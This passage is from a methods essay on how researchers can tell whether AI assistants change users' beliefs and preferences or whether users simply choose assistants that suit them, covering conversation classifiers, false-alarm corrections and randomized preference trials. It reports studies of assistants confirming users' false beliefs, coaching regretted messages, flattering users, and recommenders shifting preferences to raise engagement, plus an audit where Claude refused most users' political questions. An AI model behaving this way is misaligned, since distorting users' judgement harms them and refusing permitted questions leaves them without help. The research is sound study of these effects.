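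In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) analysed 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. For each new model, they compared the share of positive and negative posts in equal periods before and after the release. They describe a backlash at GPT-5 and a recovery at GPT-5.1. Over the three years, the share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%, so a before-and-after comparison may attribute part of a long decline in sentiment to a single release.

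These posts mainly reveal opinions of the product. A person may be furious with OpenAI and have the same mood, beliefs and wants as before. Posts are also weak evidence of changed users because people choose when to write. Imagine a forum with 900 contented members and 100 unhappy ones, none of whose moods ever change:

| | Contented members who post | Unhappy members who post | Share of posts that are unhappy |
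|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 10% |
| After the release | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 40% |

The forum seems four times as unhappy, but only because its unhappy members now have something to write about. Something similar may have happened on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where posts about updates became more common after the release and posts sharing pictures and creative prompts became less common. Following individual authors over time would help, but it would still miss everyone who reads without posting.

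The protests show that some people had become strongly attached to GPT-4o. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, classified 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found that 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment. These shares do not describe users in general, because Naito had searched for posts about the loss of GPT-4o and people who took the change calmly had little reason to post.

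Users' attachment to a model when it is retired also doesn't show how that attachment began. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people with AI companions, and none reported setting out to form a romantic relationship. Several had started by using the AI for job applications or writing projects. If they remember correctly, their wishes changed while they were using an assistant. But about half described past trauma, and many felt that the AI met needs that the people around them did not. They might have become similarly attached to a less flattering model, or to a person they happened to meet.

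### What outsiders cannot see

Outside researchers usually do not know which version a person used. To find out, they would need a dated log of the model, its written instructions, its memory settings and any rules that send some conversations to a different model. Naito limited the study to 48 hours because OpenAI was changing GPT-5 without documenting it, and a longer study would have mixed reactions to several versions. Daily replay audits like Vasilyev's can catch only the changes that affect answers to the questions they ask.

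Outside researchers also cannot keep a holdout group of users on the old version of a company's model. The nearest substitute is a standing panel of people who use different assistants and answer the same questions every month. When one company releases an update, researchers can compare its users' answers with those of a rival's users. This comparison works only if the two groups' answers were following similar trends before the update, which is doubtful because people chose their assistants. It also fails if the rival changes its model in the same month.

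Companies could do much better with the A/B tests they already run, which assign model versions to users at random and record who received which. Some companies also study trends in their conversation records, as Anthropic has done, but those records show what people write to an assistant, not how they feel or what they believe away from it. To measure that, a company would have to keep the two groups in an A/B test on different versions for some months and ask a random sample from each group the same few questions before and after.

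## Looking for influence in conversation records

Companies already hold their users' conversations, so they can search for signs of influence without recruiting study participants. Suppose an assistant calls a baker's plan brilliant, and a week later she writes that she has resigned from her job. The praise could have distorted her judgement and led her to resign, but she may have decided to resign before she opened the chat.

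### Classifying conversations that nobody reads

To protect privacy, providers have language models read the conversations, and their researchers see only totals and summaries. OpenAI's classifiers for emotional cues worked this way. Anthropic built a more general tool, *Clio* (2024). According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about privacy leaks from such tools, one model describes an aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Clio then groups similar descriptions and drops very small groups. Another model summarises each remaining group, and a third checks the summaries for names and other identifying details. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that reads conversations inside protected hardware and releases only anonymous totals.

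Researchers who cannot read the conversations they study have trouble noticing when a question produces misleading results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups used a tool now called Anthropic Insights. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, which include less casual and creative use.

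The measured rate of distortion also depends on how conversations are sampled. Clio can draw conversations at random, or draw the assistant's replies at random and then look up the conversations they came from. With the second method, a conversation with 100 replies is about ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with ten. If distortion is more common in long conversations, the second method will give a higher rate.

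### Conversations that could distort judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's tool on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion leaves a person with false beliefs. Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on him.
- Value judgement distortion leads a person to judgements that don't reflect their own values. A user might let Claude decide whether her partner is a bad person.
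- Action distortion leads a person to act against their own values, for example by sending a breakup message that Claude wrote and that they would not have written.

A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to lead to distortion. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. If a rating was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

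The approximate rates below combine the paper's figures with those in Anthropic's own summary of it.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

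Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The last column amounts to about 720 conversations with signs of reality distortion and 270 with signs of action distortion. In the first group, users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some seemed to have ended relationships or confronted people because of what they now believed. Most showed no regret. In the second group, users had sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, and some wrote "it wasn't me".

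Even these conversations don't establish that Claude influenced users. Users mostly asked for the verdicts they got, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom objected to the answers. A man who is already convinced that his neighbours are following him, and asks Claude to confirm it, might have believed it just as firmly without Claude. In most conversations with potential for reality distortion, the problem grew worse as the conversation went on, perhaps because Claude was strengthening the user's belief, or because the user was revealing more about a belief they already held.

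### False alarms about rare events

Sharma and colleagues say their rates of actual distortion are probably a lower bound, because many users never return to say what happened. But false alarms raise the rates, and when real cases are rare, even a good classifier can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

Suppose that one conversation in a thousand really distorts the user's judgement. A classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of these conversations, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, the expected results are:

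| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not distorting | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags (about 8%) are correct. Counting flags would give a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because nearly all the errors are harmless conversations flagged by mistake. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when one item in a thousand is a true case, about half of all flags are wrong even if the classifier flags only 0.1% of harmless items.

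If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the count. Let θ be the true rate and p the share of conversations flagged. The flags consist of correct ones and false alarms, so

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as classifiers:

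θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, the correct rate.

To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of conversations by hand. Suppose they check 1,000 harmless conversations and find that the classifier wrongly flagged ten of them. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. If it were 0.5%, the corrected estimate of θ would be about 0.7%, roughly seven times the true value. If it were above 1.09%, the estimate would be negative. To estimate θ to within half its true value, people would have to check roughly 190,000 harmless conversations. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for rare harms, warns that when the harm occurs in around one case in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly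 perfect.

Checking flagged conversations is usually more efficient. If people read 500 randomly chosen flagged conversations and find 41 real cases, they can estimate that between 0.06% and 0.12% of all conversations are real cases that the classifier caught. This excludes the cases it missed, whose number is harder to estimate because only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is a real case.

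Sharma and colleagues had far fewer human labels. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors such as emotional attachment, for 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient test, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

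The screening step limits false alarms, since only 7% of conversations (110,233) reached Opus. Opus rated about 1,140 of these as having severe potential for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, nearly all the severe cases (about 1,100) could be false alarms. Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out, since even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. The summaries describe many cases that sound real, but a language model also wrote them.

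The researchers did less to check the classifiers that detect actual distortion. They adjusted the instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of examples. Their rates could therefore be too high or too low, and they caution against treating any of their figures as precise.

The human-labelled conversations also came from a different source. Users had rated them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the text of the conversation with Anthropic. A classifier may make different errors on conversations that nobody chose to rate.

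### The rise in user feedback

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers decline to attribute it to any model version. It continued over several months, whereas a new model alone should cause a sudden jump. Risky topics such as relationships became more common, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

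Better models could even raise the rate by giving users less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 30 have potential for distortion and 400 are complaints about faulty code. If a better model prevents 300 of the complaints, the share with potential for distortion rises from 3% to 4.3%, although Claude treats vulnerable users exactly as before. A replay audit of the old and new models would help show whether Claude's behaviour had changed.

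Classifier errors can also distort comparisons over time, for example if the classifier misreads a newer model's style more often. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) examines three differences between groups of conversations. If each group's rate could be wrong by five percentage points, only one of these differences is certain to be in the reported direction.

### Thumbs-up for flagged conversations

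Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average when they seemed to have acted against their values. The classifier used regret as one sign of such actions, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

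This is a reason to worry about training on ratings, because a user who doesn't know he has been misled has no reason to press thumbs-down. But it doesn't show that users approved because of the distortion. They rated whole conversations, so they may have liked the sympathy or the well-written messages. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful replies.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit distorting replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and selected the reply that the reward model scored highest. The selected replies were distorting about as often as randomly chosen ones would have been, so the reward model did not strongly encourage or discourage distortion on these prompts.

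### Asking an oracle

Users' messages may show a change in how people use assistants. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat a model as an authority on personal questions that have no agreed answer. A user who asks "Should I open the shop?" is using the assistant as an oracle, while one who asks what to consider before deciding is keeping the decision to herself.

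The researchers had a language model sort about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. In WildChat, which covers February 2023 to May 2024, a growing share of personal questions asked the assistant to interpret situations or pass judgement, and a shrinking share asked it to lay out options. As a share of all prompts, only requests for interpretation rose significantly.

Another 140,834 messages came from 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which ran from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of oracle questions rose over time, and its correlation with the date was 0.80. This correlation measures how steadily the share rose, not by how much. False alarms are a smaller problem here than in the Claude study, because oracle questions make up a large share of personal questions.

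Participants ranked the ways they used AI before seeing an analysis of their own messages. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. When an oracle use was among someone's top three in the records, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for other uses. Some of the mismatch may be because participants and the classifier understood the categories differently. However, 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate, and about two-thirds expressed surprise. Questionnaires about how people use an assistant may therefore miss a change that conversation records would show.

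The donated histories can't show whether assistants caused the rise, so Cheng and colleagues turned to records from a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which randomly assigned each person a version of GPT-4o. Oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic version, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The assistant's behaviour therefore affected what people asked, and sycophancy was not the only behaviour that did so. People may not have come to want more verdicts in general, though, because someone who has just received a verdict may simply ask for another.

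### Following one person

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so their rates don't measure how many people were affected. If a million users each had 30 conversations a month, and one conversation in 1,300 showed severe potential for distortion, there would be about 23,000 such conversations. They could come from 23,000 people with one each, or from 2,300 people with ten each. The second case would be more worrying for those people, and researchers can distinguish the two only by linking conversations from the same user.

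Following individuals also shows whether their habits have changed. Suppose oracle questions make up 10% of existing users' messages, and an equal number of new users arrive for whom the figure is 30%. If everyone writes equally often, the overall share doubles to 20%, although no one's habits have changed. The main trend in the donated histories has this weakness because it pools all participants' messages in each three-month period. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate changes in people's behaviour from changes in the models or in who was using them.

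In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that users quickly formed stable habits in how they wrote to the chatbot. If people form the habit of asking for verdicts just as quickly, a study that starts with established users will miss much of the change, and a rise in such requests across all users may be due in large part to newcomers.

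Even a change within one person may reflect events in their life. One participant in the oracle study said they tended to let AI decide for them when stressed and went back to working things out for themselves when life calmed down.

### What the records leave out

Conversation records don't show that a user has adopted a false belief, followed bad advice or stopped seeing a friend unless the user mentions it. One company's records also leave out the user's conversations with other assistants, and those in which a friend talked the user out of a false belief or a bad decision.

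Researchers can fill some of these gaps by asking people to donate their chat histories and answer questions about their lives. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT records, then donated them and completed a survey. The files can show which model wrote each reply and which replies the user rated, two things outside researchers otherwise rarely know.

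*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tested a way to link chats to later events. A browser extension asked people to reflect after a conversation with an assistant, and again after email activity on a related subject. For example, if the baker asked for advice about her lease, a later email from the landlord could prompt a question about how the advice turned out. Only eight people took part, for two weeks, so the study mainly shows that the method can work.

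Other people donate their logs because something has gone wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people whose conversations showed signs of delusions. Journalists had confirmed some of the events described in the logs, which a classifier could not have done. But logs from people who come forward cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are.

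Even in an ordinary survey, people who donate their chats differ from other users. Zhang and colleagues found that the Character.AI users they surveyed were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or disclosed more to them, and less likely if they used chatbots intensively or reported high well-being. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical model of who donates, but the correction depends on how accurate that model is. In the oracle study, 52 of the 139 people who qualified to donate completed the task.

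Many people hesitate to share their conversation records because they are so private. Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Wrapped*, collected data on 48,495 conversations from 82 American adults, and found people hesitant to share even when the researchers promised not to retain the data. They have some reason to hesitate, since *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found that personal traits could still be inferred from the anonymised histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Conversation histories may also describe relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) recommends letting participants change what they share as a study goes on, because they can't know at the start what they will later confide.

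Cheng and colleagues protected their donors by collecting only the classifier's labels, so they could not check those labels against the text of the messages. Researchers could ask donors to let a person read a small random sample of their conversations. This would expose less than a full donation and still let researchers estimate the classifier's errors.

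## Separating influence from users choosing models that suit them

Surveys and conversation records can show that one assistant's users differ from another's, but they may have differed before they signed up. Imagine that people who use assistant A rate their confidence in their own plans at 62 out of 100 on average, while people who use assistant B rate theirs at 50. Both companies asked the same question at sign-up, and these same people then averaged 60 and 50. The gap splits into two parts:

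62 − 50 = (60 − 50) + [(62 − 60) − (50 − 50)]

12 = 10 + 2.

Ten of the 12 points were there before people started using A. The other 2 might be influence, but people who start out confident might also gain confidence faster than others, whichever assistant they use. The 10 points may also include influence, because a rival assistant could have influenced someone who used it for two years before joining A.

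### Who picks which assistant

People sort themselves between assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared the output of four AI systems, then picked which to use. Republicans were more likely to pick Grok and Democrats to pick Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid participants for accuracy.

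*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites early evidence that Republicans on the social network X tend to pick Grok over the more neutral Perplexity for checking facts. In one of the paper's experiments, Americans used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, in random order. The chatbots changed people's trust in news headlines even when the user and the chatbot had opposing political leanings. So people's choice of assistant is a poor guide to which assistants can influence them.

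Sorting can also widen the gap between two groups of users over time without changing anyone. Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users, each with a fixed political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and four models that started out nearly alike. In each round, users tended to choose models close to their own position. Each model then moved towards the average feedback f from its own users, with a slight pull back towards the centre. If z(t) is a model's position in round t, then

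z(t + 1) = z(t) + 0.05 × [f − z(t)] − 0.01 × z(t).

A model at 0.10 whose users average 0.30 moves to 0.10 + 0.010 − 0.001 = 0.109. It then attracts slightly more conservative users, whose feedback moves it further in the same direction. Over 100 rounds, the models drifted apart, and so did their audiences, although no simulated user changed position. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, most of the drift disappeared.

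An assistant and its users can therefore grow more alike because the users shape the assistant. The simulation shows only that this could happen. It assumed that users cared about politics nearly as much as the experiment allows. The models did not diverge when users cared less or when the pull to the centre was stronger.

### When low scorers leave

The average can also rise because of who stops using an assistant. Suppose that 80 users have a confidence of 30 and another 20 have a confidence of 80, for an average of 40. If 20 of the low scorers leave, the average becomes

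(60 × 30 + 20 × 80) / 80 = 42.5,

though nobody changed. To avoid this error, researchers can compare the remaining users with their own earlier scores. Those 80 people averaged 42.5 at the start too, so their change is zero.

That correction fails if people stop using the assistant because they are changing. Suppose that over six months, events in people's lives raise half the users' confidence by 5 points and lower the other half's by 5. If everyone whose confidence fell stops using the assistant, every remaining user will show a 5-point gain, and the assistant will appear to have caused it. To avoid this error, researchers have to keep surveying the people who left, which a company can seldom do after those people close their accounts.

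The WildChat logs contain signs that users who vary their wording less are more likely to leave. Zhu and colleagues compared 2,032 long-term users, who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days, with people who used the service less. The long-term users already varied their wording more in their first five sessions, but individual users varied theirs less over time. Because of this selective leaving, someone who only compared long-term users with newcomers could wrongly conclude that experience makes people vary their wording more.

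### What each explanation predicts

A gap between the users of two assistants, or of two versions of one assistant, has at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Differences at sign-up | After a version change | Random assignment | Rollback to the old version | Some weeks without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at entry | Yes | Existing users stay the same, but newcomers may differ | No gap | Existing users stay the same | Gap remains |
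| Selective leaving | Between those who will stay and those who will leave | The average moves as people leave | Gap among those who remain, but none if researchers count everyone | The average moves back only if people return | Individual scores stay the same |
| Users adapting how they use the tool | None needed | Requests change, then settle | Gap in requests, but not in beliefs or mood | Old habits may return | No effect on beliefs or mood |
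| Outside events | None needed | Change follows the date of the event, on either version | No gap | No response | Change continues |
| Influence | None needed | Change starts after the release, among people who received it | Gap | Change reverses, or persists if it is durable | Change fades, or persists if it is durable |

Rolling back the model and having users take a break from the assistant can't always separate influence from self-selection. If a gap between the users of different models remains after both, the users may have differed from the start, or the assistant may have changed them permanently. A gap that closes is better evidence of influence, provided that a comparison group doesn't change in a similar way.

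Timing alone cannot separate influence from selective leaving, because a bad update can drive some people away in the same week that it starts to affect others. Random assignment rules out choice at entry and outside events as explanations, and it also rules out selective leaving if researchers follow everyone they assigned. It doesn't rule out adaptation, because people given different tools learn to use them differently. To separate adaptation from influence, researchers need to measure something outside the chat, such as how the baker rates her plan in a survey. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

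### Users who learn how to use the tool

To study adaptation, Zhu and colleagues separated what people asked for from how they asked. In "Please write a Python program", for example, writing the program is the task and "please" is part of the wording. Long-term users kept bringing new kinds of task, about two every three sessions. But they settled on two to four ways of wording a request within about five sessions, and rarely added more.

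To check that this was a change within users, the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions. Shuffling keeps the same people and messages, so any pattern due to who was in the data would remain. The trend towards uniform wording almost disappeared, so it depended on the order in which people wrote their messages.

The team then looked at 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and moved to GPT-4 when it came out. Their last few requests to GPT-3.5 were worded similarly, but their first requests to GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a new user's early requests differ from one another. A company that saw its users' messages change like this after an update might suspect that the new version had influenced them, when they were only finding out what worked.

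These 246 people chose to switch, however, perhaps because they had a new kind of work to do. The comparison is also uneven, because the GPT-3.5 requests were closer in time to one another than to the GPT-4 requests. Zhu and colleagues make no causal claim, and their data, from 2023 and 2024, cover only the first message of each session.

Their results on politeness show how hard it is to tell whether users formed a habit in the chat or already had it. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. To allow for people who are polite everywhere, the researchers gave each user their own baseline in the statistical model, and early use still strongly predicted later use. But the model treats those baselines as unrelated to early use, even though habitually polite people are more likely to say "please" from the start.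 The habit may therefore have existed before the first session.

### Letting half the participants choose

An ordinary randomized trial removes self-selection, but it doesn't show how large the self-selection was, or whether an assistant affects people who want it differently from those who don't. Medical researchers have a design for this, described by PCORI, an American institute that funds health research. They first randomly assign each patient to a random group or a choice group. They then randomly assign treatments within the random group, while patients in the choice group pick their own.

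Applied to assistants A and B, such a trial might give these average confidence scores, with half of the choice group picking each assistant:

| | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Random group | 59 | 55 |
| Choice group | 62 | 50 |

The random group shows that A raises confidence by 4 points more than B does, on average. The people assigned to B are a mixture. Half would have chosen B and should average 50, as they do in the choice group. If x is the average with B for those who would have chosen A, then

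0.5 × x + 0.5 × 50 = 55, so x = 60.

People who prefer A score 62 with it and would have scored 60 with B, so A's effect on them is 2 points. The other 10 points of the gap in the choice group are self-selection. The same reasoning gives the average with A, y, for people who prefer B:

0.5 × 62 + 0.5 × y = 59, so y = 56.

They score 50 with B, so A would raise their confidence by 6 points. In this example, A has its largest effect on people who would not have chosen it, which would matter if an employer made everyone use it. *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* shows that the design can estimate the effect on everyone, on people who would choose the treatment and on people who would not.

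The design needs many participants because dividing by 0.5 doubles the random error in the average of 55. If only a tenth of people preferred A, the division would multiply that error by ten. The calculation also assumes that an assistant has the same effect on a person whether they chose it or were randomly assigned it.

Researchers who already have a randomized trial can add the choice group later. *On measuring and reducing selection bias with a quasi-doubly randomized preference trial* did this with class time in an introductory economics course, repeating a randomized experiment and changing only that students chose for themselves. The difference between the two results measures the selection bias, and the researchers could then check how much adjusting for students' backgrounds reduced it. A similar study of assistants would show whether adjusting for people's answers about their loneliness,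 politics and earlier AI use is enough to make non-randomized comparisons of users trustworthy.

### Forced moves and voluntary switches

Sometimes a company moves users to another model without letting them choose whether or when to switch, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o. Users can still leave, so a study has to follow those who cancel. If the company moves people in batches in random order, those still waiting serve as a holdout group. This takes little extra effort if the company was going to release the model gradually anyway.

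Researchers don't need the company's cooperation to follow people who switch by choice. If influence explained the whole 12-point gap between A and B, people who moved from B to A should eventually gain about 12 points. If self-selection explained all of it, their scores should not change. Moves from A to B are harder to interpret, because people who leave A may keep any confidence it gave them.

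But people usually switch for a reason. A woman who has just won her first big customer may switch to A because she needs help with orders, and her confidence would have risen even if she had not switched. Checking for earlier trends, as with updates, would not help if she won the customer and switched in the same week.

### Does using an assistant create a taste for it?

In the experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, 71% of participants went back to a model they had preferred before. Using the model may have made them want it again, or they may have had steady tastes. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by assigning people to models at random and then letting them choose.

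In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or another participant. Before being assigned, the 944 participants in the main analysis recalled the experience and said which partner they would prefer. The text conversations lasted five minutes, with GPT-4o as the AI in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

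The conversation clearly affected people's choices, but perhaps not mainly by making them like AI more. Before talking to anyone, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group preferred the AI. Afterward, that share was about 2 points higher in the AI group and about 17 points lower in the human group. The second question was worded differently, so the changes within each group are only a rough guide. Still, they fit the possibility that talking with a kind stranger reminded people that they like talking to people.

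The conversations may also have influenced participants in an ordinary way, by teaching them what talking to an AI or a person is like. Those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and those who talked to a person found that person less judgmental than they had expected.

Ratings of the AI depended heavily on whether people had wanted it. Those who had wanted the AI rated it above a human partner on empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction. Those who had wanted a person but got the AI generally rated it no higher than others rated a human, except on satisfaction. A language model scored the AI's replies in the transcripts as equally empathetic for both groups. An assistant's own users, most of whom chose it, will therefore tend to rate it higher than other people would.

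Shi and colleagues also report new results from the month-long ChatGPT trial, in which chance decided what people talked about. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

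Over the same month, the share of all participants who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The natural reading is that confiding in ChatGPT, or using it freely, makes people more willing to confide in it again. This fits the steering trial, in which using a warmer model for a month raised people's interest in AI companionship.

However, the "before" column shows that the personal and non-personal groups already differed by 11.4 points. With about 327 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 trials. One possible cause is selective dropout, since these figures cover only people who completed the trial, and anyone who disliked telling a chatbot about themselves had more reason to quit the personal group. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences, which accounts for that, but would not account for anyone who quit because the daily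 conversations were putting them off AI. Their absence would make the rise look larger than it was.

### Methods from recommender research

Researchers have worked on the same problem for longer in recommender systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube and Amazon. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon, sees a recommended hat and clicks on it. Counting such clicks attributes 10–30% of a site's activity to recommendations, which is an overestimate because many people who need gloves also need a hat and would have searched for one anyway. Counting how often users follow an assistant's advice exaggerates its influence in the same way.

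*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts to estimate what people would have watched otherwise. The study took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, each by a different rule, such as always taking the top suggestion.

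The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had, and the difference was largest for the most partisan users. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, at least since YouTube changed its system in 2019.

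The method takes each person's tastes after 60 videos as given. If YouTube's recommendations had led someone to like far-right videos over the previous five years, the study would treat that as the person's own preference. The bots have no tastes that could change, so the study can estimate how the system affects what people watch, but not whether it changes what they want.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate changes in what people want. They trained a model on records of what a system had offered each user and what the user had picked. The model estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and it is trained so that those estimates predict the user's next pick. Researchers can then simulate how preferences would change under a new recommender before any real person uses it.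 For comparison, they simulate a recommender that offers items at random, to approximate how preferences would drift without a system steering them.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that looked only at the next choice. When recommendations were judged by users' initial preferences, the long-run recommender scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the other. It got its higher engagement partly by changing what users liked, as in the example of Bob. Judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, it scored −1.09, but the model trained to estimate this score gave 2.05, which made the recommender look much safer than it was. The estimates still ranked it below a recommender trained to avoid such shifts. The researchers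 had also designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement, and they had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices.

### Where chat differs

These methods only partly carry over to assistants. A bot can watch the next video in someone's history regardless of what YouTube recommends, but a recorded chat message may not make sense after a different reply from the assistant. Replay audits face the same difficulty.

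Random recommendations are still videos someone might watch, but a random reply to a question about a lease is useless. Studies therefore have to compare an assistant with an alternative, such as an older version or a search engine, and none of these alternatives shows how a person's preferences would have changed naturally. The model built by Carroll and colleagues also learns from the options people reject, but chat users type whatever they like, so there is no list of rejected options.

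YouTube recommends different videos to different people, but each video is the same for everyone, so researchers can score it once. An assistant writes a new answer for each user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six assistants with invented users who revealed their politics in small talk before asking a political question. The assistants' answers, and whether they answered at all, could depend on who was asking. Claude, for instance, refused to answer most users but engaged more with conservatives, without taking their side.

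Selection and influence are harder to separate when an assistant affects some users more than others. If assistant A encourages confident people more than hesitant ones, its average effect will change with the mix of people who choose it, even if the model stays the same. An estimate from one group of users may therefore not hold for another group using the same version.

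## Testing whether training produced the influence

A randomized trial can show that a new version of an assistant makes people surer of their plans than the old version did, but not why the new version behaves that way. If the influence is learned, it should grow as training on the user-feedback reward continues, and shrink if the developer removes that reward and keeps everything else the same. It should push users in whichever direction raises ratings or return visits, and appear mainly with users for whom the push has that effect. Incidental influence can produce any one of these patterns, so researchers also have to rule out other causes.

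### Following the influence through training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to different checkpoints and compare how much people's beliefs, moods or preferences change. If training on user feedback produced the influence, it should be small before that training starts and grow during it.

Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, so a trial of five checkpoints would need more than 30,000. Researchers can recruit fewer people by first replaying the same conversations to every checkpoint to find the stage at which the behaviour changes, then running the trial on only the checkpoints just before and after it.

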